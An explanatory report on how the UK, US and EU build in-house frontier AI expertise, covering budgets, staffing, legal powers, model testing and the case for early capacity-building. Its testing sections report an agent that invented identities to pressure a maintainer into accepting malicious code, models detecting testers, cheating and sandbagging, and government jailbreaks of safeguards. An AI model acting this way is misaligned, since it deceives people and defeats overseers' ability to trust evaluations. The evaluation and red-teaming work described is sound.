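# Government In-House Expertise on Frontier AI: Its Value Under Pause, Race and Cooperation

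## What does it mean for a government to have its own frontier AI experts?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies build these models, and most governments have depended on the same companies to learn what the models can do and where they are dangerous. Since late 2023, several governments have tried to reduce that dependence by hiring their own specialists. The best known of the new offices is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The United States has a smaller counterpart inside its Commerce Department. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office that also enforces the 2024 AI Act.

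Rishi Sunak told The New York Times that he created the British institute as prime minister because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

In-house expertise here means technical specialists whom the state employs or borrows on secondment, and who have the access to AI models and the computing power to do their own work. Advice bought from a contractor does not count, nor does a briefing from an AI company. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release. Without the access or the computing power, the same staff could still advise ministers, but they would mostly be commenting on other people's results.

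The offices use different terms for what are, in practice, much the same few dozen models. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and as adopted in 2024 it presumed that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page that sets out the American center's mandate, now refers to "SI systems", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence.

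### Testing, reading and hiring

The word "expertise" covers at least three abilities, and a government can have one of them without the others.

Testing is the most visible part of these experts' work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times describes four UK AISI staff testing a chatbot's safeguards by asking it how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. To measure ability, testers set a model a task of known difficulty, such as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Testing requires people who know how to get the best out of a model, because an unskilled tester can mistake their own failure for the model's.

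Reading technical evidence that others supply is less visible and probably takes up more of the working day. Companies publish long safety reports with their models, and someone in government has to judge whether the tests were hard enough, whether the testers had the strongest version of the model and whether the results support the company's conclusion, then explain the answer in a form that a minister can use. UK AISI did this in November 2026, when it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute judged that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain. It also told him that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques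 would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had also spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Without the institute, they would have been his main technical source.

Hiring is an ability in its own right as well as a precondition for the other two, because frontier models change within months and a team that cannot replace the people who leave soon loses the other two abilities. UK AISI drew its senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, although the companies pay far more than it does.

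These elements matter most in combination, because a government can have one and lack another it needs to make use of it. A ministry can commission tests from an outside laboratory but employ nobody who can tell whether the tests were any good. It can employ excellent people but find that no company will give them a model. A regulator can have a legal right to a company's documents but too few staff who understand them. Judging by the staff numbers below, the EU is close to this last position.

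### Pause, race and cooperation

In-house expertise is worth examining in general, and not only through one institute's record, because people disagree about what states should do about frontier AI. In a pause, one state alone or several by agreement halt or deliberately slow frontier AI development. In a race, states or companies compete to reach more capable AI first. Under cooperation, states share evidence and rules on AI while development continues. These approaches can overlap. Two governments can exchange test results on biological weapons while their companies race each other, and an agreed pause requires some cooperation as well as someone who can check that development has stopped.

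Advocates of in-house expertise claim that the same people and skills, in testing models and judging evidence, would be useful to a government in a pause, a race or a period of cooperation. A government can therefore start building that expertise before it knows which strategy it or the rest of the world will follow.

The mandates of existing offices give this some initial support. NIST asks the American center to assess US and adversary systems and the state of international AI competition, and to help secure American dominance of international standards. Those tasks suit a race. Burnham, by contrast, offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish details of new international standards for the G20 governments to discuss. Yet both offices test models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattack and biology, so governments with different aims do seek similar expertise.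 This is far from proof that the expertise is equally useful to each. Neither office has had to verify that anyone stopped training a model, so their work also doesn't show how useful the expertise would be under a pause.

### The British, American and European offices

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. It is less clear how much access the developers give. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both can be true if companies discuss their general methods but not the details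 of training.

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 CAISSI. Its mandate makes it the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's page lists no staff number. The best available indication is a July 2026 Transformer article, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center.

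The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. The office is a different sort of body from the other two. The Commission describes six units and two advisers, with lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants alongside the technologists, and some of the units promote European AI instead of supervising anyone. Its total headcount is therefore a poor comparison with UK AISI's technical staff. Soares (2026) obtained a breakdown of the headcount from a Commission official for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

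| | UK AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | November 2023 | November 2023 (announcement) | 24 January 2024 |
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission, communications and technology directorate |
| Technical staff | Over 100, by DSIT's count | Under a third of UK AISI's total staff, on Transformer's comparison | 38 in the AI safety unit, most of them technical; 145 staff in all, according to Soares |
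| Annual budget | £66m in 2025/26; £60m planned for 2026/27, before new money in October 2026 | Up to $10m from Congress, plus about $5m a year from a two-year loan | Part of the EU budget |
| Access to models | Before release, by voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | By legal demand since 2 August 2026 |
| Legal powers | None over companies | None over companies | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and propose fines, which the Commission imposes |

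Other governments have looser versions. Japan opened an institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University the same year. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the federal innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years, and South Korea launched one the same month inside a state-funded electronics research institute. China's counterpart, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. The Singaporean, Korean and Chinese arrangements rely on the staff of their host institutions, so their expertise is only loosely in-house.

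### Why the budget comparisons disagree

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Four months earlier, Transformer reported about $15 million for the center and almost six times as much for UK AISI. Official figures account for both ratios, because the two outlets seem to have counted different funds for both the American and British bodies.

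For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" through the center. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes this wording from the explanatory statement, which makes the $10 million a ceiling rather than a guaranteed sum. Members of the House repeated the figure in a letter to the appropriations committee, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer reports that the center is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The full appropriation plus half the loan would come to $15 million for one year.

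In Britain, DSIT (2025), in its research and development plans to 2029/30, allotted UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million in each of the next four years, £240 million in all. The institute's own website still advertised £66 million a year in June 2026, after the lower figure had taken effect. For the exchange rate, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the British budget is the following multiple of the American one:

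| | US center at $10m | US center at $15m |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI at £60m (about $80m) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| UK AISI at £66m (about $88m) | 8.8 | 5.9 |

The Associated Press's "one-eighth" matches the current British budget compared with the appropriation alone. Transformer's "almost six times" matches the previous year's British budget compared with the appropriation plus the loan. Neither outlet shows its calculation, so this is a reconstruction, but the figures match closely. The fairest multiple is a little over five for money available during 2026 and eight for ongoing funding, because the loan runs out.

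Two larger British figures come without a stated number of years, so comparing them with a one-year American figure can overstate the gap. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the sum was in the Budget. If ministers spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the annual budget would rise to £100 million, more than thirteen times the present American appropriation. Before this announcement, the government planned to keep the budget flat in cash terms, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations.

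Congress has considered narrowing the gap. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which was before the House science committee in June 2026, would raise the center's authorised funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill proposed $100 million.

None of these sums includes computing. UK AISI gets priority use of public supercomputers on top of its budget. Because it runs thousands of automated prompts against each model, this access may be worth a sizeable share of that budget.

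### Experts without powers, and powers without many experts

UK AISI has more specialists than either of the other offices but no statutory power over any company. In November 2026 Burnham still had to ask AI companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute does have standing with both the government and the companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the companies evidently find its tests worth having. When Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public for fear of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. But Anthropic chose to give that access, and Anthropic or another company could decline in future.

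The American center has the same legal position but much less influence. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration's export controls took the model offline, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on that decision. Neither institute can compel anyone, so statutory powers don't explain the difference in influence. Money and headcount explain part of it, and proximity to the head of government seems to explain much of the rest, though proximity is less dependable than a statute.

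Companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It spent that year receiving information from companies and holding technical discussions about compliance, according to a law firm's newsletter (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

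Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out an escalating procedure. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the provider to reduce the risk and, at the extreme, to restrict or withdraw the model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattack among the systemic risks. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. There is a large but temporary gap, because most providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

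Published counts of the EU's technical staff for frontier AI range from 35 to 71, mostly because they cover different units. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the evaluation unit. The Commission official who spoke to Soares gave 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the two units. The Commission has also proposed 38 new posts, which are easily confused with the 38 existing safety staff. AP presents the new posts as people about to start monitoring companies, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis likewise expects them during 2027.

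The safety unit is the right place to look for specialists who could evaluate a frontier model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That means at least 20 technical staff. The true number may be nearer 35, but even then the EU has about a third as many technical staff as UK AISI, and it has legal duties that UK AISI does not.

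People who follow the office closely consider this too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. European Parliament member Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has the right to appoint independent experts, but this helps less than it might because, according to Lawfare, qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer.

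There is little evidence about how the Commission uses its new powers. Forkast (2026), a trade outlet whose account deserves some caution, reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had fined nobody by early September. If so, the two enforcement units had just over two people, including lawyers, for each company whose answers they would have to read. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, urged the office to concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

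## What can a government learn by testing models itself?

A government that tests a frontier model directly can learn what the model can do under stated conditions and whether its safeguards withstand an expert attack. Tests are much weaker evidence of what the model will do once people use it in practice.

Outside the EU, government testing begins with a voluntary agreement. UK AISI relies on the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each with a commitment to work with the institute, and on its own research partnership with Google DeepMind. On 5 May 2026 the US center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements build on earlier partnerships, cover testing before and after release, and allow some of the work in classified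 settings.

NIST also announced that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its wording also covers post-release assessments and other research, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 models were tested before release. The figure also isn't comparable with DSIT's count of more than 30 models for UK AISI, because one model can go through several evaluations.

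### What the company hands over and what it gets back

What testers can learn depends heavily on which version of the model the company supplies. They want the safeguards off when measuring ability, because they can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. They also need a version with the safeguards on to measure how well those work, preferably with some information about how they operate.

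OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the British institute, when testing protections against biological misuse, received model variants with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave British and American testers live scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. This access makes testers faster and more thorough, but ordinary attackers don't have it, so defeating a safeguard with it doesn't prove that a criminal could do the same.

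Testers report to the developer while the work is going on. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly weekly from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

How testers' findings reach ministers is harder to trace. In the US, evaluators from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security that the center convenes. In Britain, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns findings into advice for businesses, and the prime minister listens to the institute's chief technology officer. The letter to Burnham in November 2026 is probably the clearest public example of technical findings reaching the top of a government.

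### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, show how such an evaluation works. The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, whereas a real attacker has to string together dozens of steps across many machines.

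The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a company network of four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI's estimate that this would take a human 20 hours is only a rough guide to difficulty, since individual experts could well be faster or slower.

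In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving near that limit.

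A month later the institute had a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. This range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the earlier version had got stuck on its ordinary office-computing stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10 on "The Last Ones", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

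Testers repeat the attempts because the same model can take a different path each time and get a different result. Ten is still a small number. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* independent attempts is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. Working backwards from a result gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with it:

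| Completions | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version, May) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 21% to 40% |

A model with a true success rate of 7% would complete three or more of ten attempts only about one time in 40. A model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as rarely.

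The two Mythos intervals overlap heavily. If both versions were equally good and completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The doubling from April to May is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. There is better evidence in "Cooling Tower", which the later version completed and the earlier version had failed.

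The width of the interval matters less to a minister worried about attacks, though, because an attacker can try more than once. Even at a true success rate of 7%, someone with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs are enough to establish that the model can do this, but too few to rank it closely against a rival.

The test results are also specific to the range. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

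### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents (models that work through a task on their own with software tools) internet access so they could download what they needed. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

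In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

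Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, as did one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model goes out of bounds. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, the binomial arithmetic above doesn't apply.

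The design of the test also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. The instructions also did not say how the agents could use the internet, although OpenAI (2026) notes that they named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error only partly explains the behaviour. UK AISI was unsure when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

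The incident shows that a current model can try to deceive real people to complete a task without being told to. Simulations are a safer way to study how often this would happen elsewhere. In September UK AISI published a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The episode also reflects badly on the testers. The activity began on 25 July, but they did not discover it until the 28th, after which they contained it within about an hour. They found it through general security monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It has since begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

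A ministry that tests dangerous models with their safeguards off operates more like a hazardous laboratory than a policy unit. It needs security staff as well as AI researchers, and a containment failure can hurt the public.

### What developers changed after government tests

Government findings have led to changes in products. In July 2025 CAISI's specialists tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

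UK AISI's work on biological misuse produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. Government testers also developed a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's safeguards, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a class of harmful requests. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response, because blocking only that technique would have left the underlying weakness in place.

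The companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, published these accounts on the same day in September 2025. NIST endorsed them and referred readers to the companies' posts. The accounts are still fairly good evidence, since they describe specific flaws and repairs, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own products.

In 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI updated the safeguards in response. But a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the government could not tell whether the fix worked.

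Companies also make such findings. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) credits researchers at Amazon with finding a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers thought both versions extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of the government's opinion.

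In all of these cases the developer changed the safeguards around a model. None of the accounts describes a company delaying or abandoning a release because of something a government tester found, possibly because the problems were fixable. Most of the evidence that government testing influences developers therefore concerns fixes to safeguards.

### Why a careful test can still mislead

Testers have little time before a release, and the model may change afterwards. The newer checkpoint made the April results for Mythos Preview out of date within about a month. Some behaviour takes longer to appear than any pre-release test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before using the model more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged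 only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that pre-deployment evaluation is necessary but can't be the main means of control.

Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI uses a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks to estimate the longest task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple supporting software. These restrictions keep results comparable over the years, but the institute acknowledges that they understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the measure.

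Even with the limit in place, the suite is becoming too easy. It has only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models beat that trend as well. A government that had commissioned only one study in late 2025 would have kept planning around the eight-month estimate after the institute had revised it.

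Some models can apparently work out who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures, and inferred who its human operator was. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes methods for detecting such misbehaviour as still at an early stage, because the tester must establish what a model will do, not just what it can do.

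In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a model's score above its real ability, and deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging, lowers it. Testers have to read the records of what the model did before they can trust the score.

Voluntary access makes each of these problems harder, because the company decides when testers get the model and how much they see. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside the testers and a large amount of computing power. This would give testers more time and let them run more attempts, but they would also rely on the company for more of what they need.

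### Could outside evaluators do the same work?

Much of the technical work doesn't require a government. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to UK AISI's 4.7, and the institute cites them in support of its own trend. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced an open set of cyber ranges, including decoy systems and defensive pressure of the kind that "The Last Ones" lacks. It found that frontier systems could complete a meaningful share of realistic attacks, but often gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, fell for decoys and left warning signs for defenders. After the July incident, UK AISI asked METR for an independent review.

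Containment is a poor reason to prefer either public or private testers, because private evaluators are no more immune to accidents than public ones. In July 2026 Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI that a supposedly isolated test had been connected to the internet by mistake. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Anthropic traced four incidents involving its own models to tests with a similar misconfiguration, all built by one evaluation partner.

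In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could see how a model behaves in internal use, which is where Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared. If the companies keep these promises, embedded evaluators might in some respects learn more than UK AISI does from outside.

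On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring its auditor's conclusions. A company can't ignore them without penalty in a US state that makes audits compulsory.

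Governments have some things that no auditor can supply, most clearly classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs to know which information is dangerous, and much of that information is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories contributed this knowledge when they worked with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear misuse. Anthropic has since deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Governments' advantage is probably smaller in cybersecurity, where private firms see many attacks themselves.

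Legal power is a weaker argument for in-house testing than it seems. Of the three main offices, only the EU's has any, and a government with that power can still hire others to do the testing. The Commission, for example, can appoint outside experts.

Public accountability favours government testers somewhat more. Ministers answer to a legislature for what UK AISI does, while a private evaluator answers mainly to its clients and its own board. The institute also published a detailed account of the July incident, including its own mistakes. But this accountability has limits in practice. The institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the British government did not make staff available either.

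A government could therefore reasonably buy much of its testing and keep in-house the work that depends on secret information, but it would still need staff who could judge the tests it bought. If a contractor reported that a new model had failed all ten attempts at a simulated attack, a specialist would know that the true success rate could be as high as 31%, while an official with no technical background might be reassured. The specialist would also ask how many tokens the model could use, whether its safeguards were off, whether the company meant to release this version, and whether anyone had checked the records for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The government would also need someone to decide, before the contract began, whether the test could access the internet and who had the authority to stop it.

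This takes far fewer people than UK AISI employs, and a handful of good readers with a testing budget may be the sensible choice for a smaller country. They would probably still need to run some tests of their own. UK AISI's staff designed the July evaluation themselves, yet they learned how its instructions had gone wrong only by going back through the records of the runs.

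## Why build this expertise before choosing a strategy?

Even a small team of good specialists takes time to assemble, so a government has to start before it knows which decisions the team will advise on. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes the fullest case for starting early. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy AI regulation for now and use the time to build the ability to regulate well, so that as many choices as possible stay open. Their programme also includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and better security at AI companies, but they consider recruiting and keeping top talent the most important factor in building government capacity.

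### The argument from four premises

Winter and Bullock start from the premise that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They leave it to others to defend this premise. In a later article, Bullock (2026) relies on a weaker one, arguing that even a small chance of transformative AI within 15 years or so is enough.

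They also assume that nobody can say with confidence what such systems will do or which rules would suit them. Their evidence is the poor record of early rules. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost under $6 million, so the threshold would already have been out of date.

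They argue that some government oversight is inevitable for a technology this powerful with both civilian and military uses. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. That comparison helps only if AI turns out to matter militarily on a similar scale, so this premise assumes that transformative AI is coming.

Finally, they argue that the necessary institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and pass laws that give officials suitable powers.

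If all this is right, a government will probably have to act, perhaps within a decade, on a technology it can't yet predict, and it will act badly unless it has spent years preparing. It is too early to write detailed rules, but the government can already hire people who would help with whatever rules it needs later.

The case for building expertise early depends most on the claim about lead time, which Winter and Bullock mark with the word "crucially" in their conclusion. If transformative AI were not coming, their policies would be mostly redundant, as they concede. If its effects were predictable, governments could write the rules now. If it needed no oversight, the experts would have few decisions to inform. But if a government could build a competent institute in a few weeks, it could accept every other premise and still reasonably wait until the need was clear.

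### How much lead time does a government need?

Other analysts agree about the delay. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective safeguards take time to develop. It adds that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. The evidence here is more expert agreement than measurement.

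At Seoul in 2024, Germany committed to supporting the development of AI safety institutes, but its National Security Council didn't decide to found a German one until 8 June 2026, according to LawAI (2026). The institute therefore took roughly two years to get even a formal basis. Much of that delay was presumably political hesitation rather than necessary work, so a frightened government might move faster.

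Acting quickly also causes problems. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to the model weeks later. This partly supports the case for preparation, but the US already had a testing center by then, so hiring experts early evidently doesn't guarantee an orderly response.

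Keeping an option open also costs money every year. At the £60 million a year that the British government had planned for UK AISI, a state would spend £600 million over Winter and Bullock's ten years. It could not save money by hiring a team and leaving it idle, because knowledge of particular models becomes outdated within months. Hiring routes, secure computers, agreements with companies and experience of running tests probably last longer. A team maintains these by using them, and it does useful work in the meantime. For example, government tests found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then repaired.

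### What a test is worth

A small example shows where the value of expertise comes from. Suppose a minister must either restrict a new model or allow its release, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model costs 10 in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous one costs 200. Restricting a dangerous model or releasing a harmless one costs nothing. The figures are illustrative, and the unit could be a billion pounds.

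Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The minister should therefore restrict the model, even though it is probably harmless.

Now suppose government experts have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The minister restricts any model the test flags and allows the rest.

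| Model | Test result | Probability | Decision | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 8% | Restrict | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous | Missed | 2% | Release | 200 | 4.0 |
| Harmless | Wrongly flagged | 9% | Restrict | 10 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | Cleared | 81% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | | **4.9** |

The expected cost falls from 9 to 4.9, so the test is worth 4.1 before subtracting the cost of testing. The minister also imposes restrictions in 17% of cases instead of all of them. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government could regulate harshly and clumsily. In this example, restricting in every case is the rational choice for a minister who doesn't have the test result, which is one reason a company that dislikes regulation might still want competent officials.

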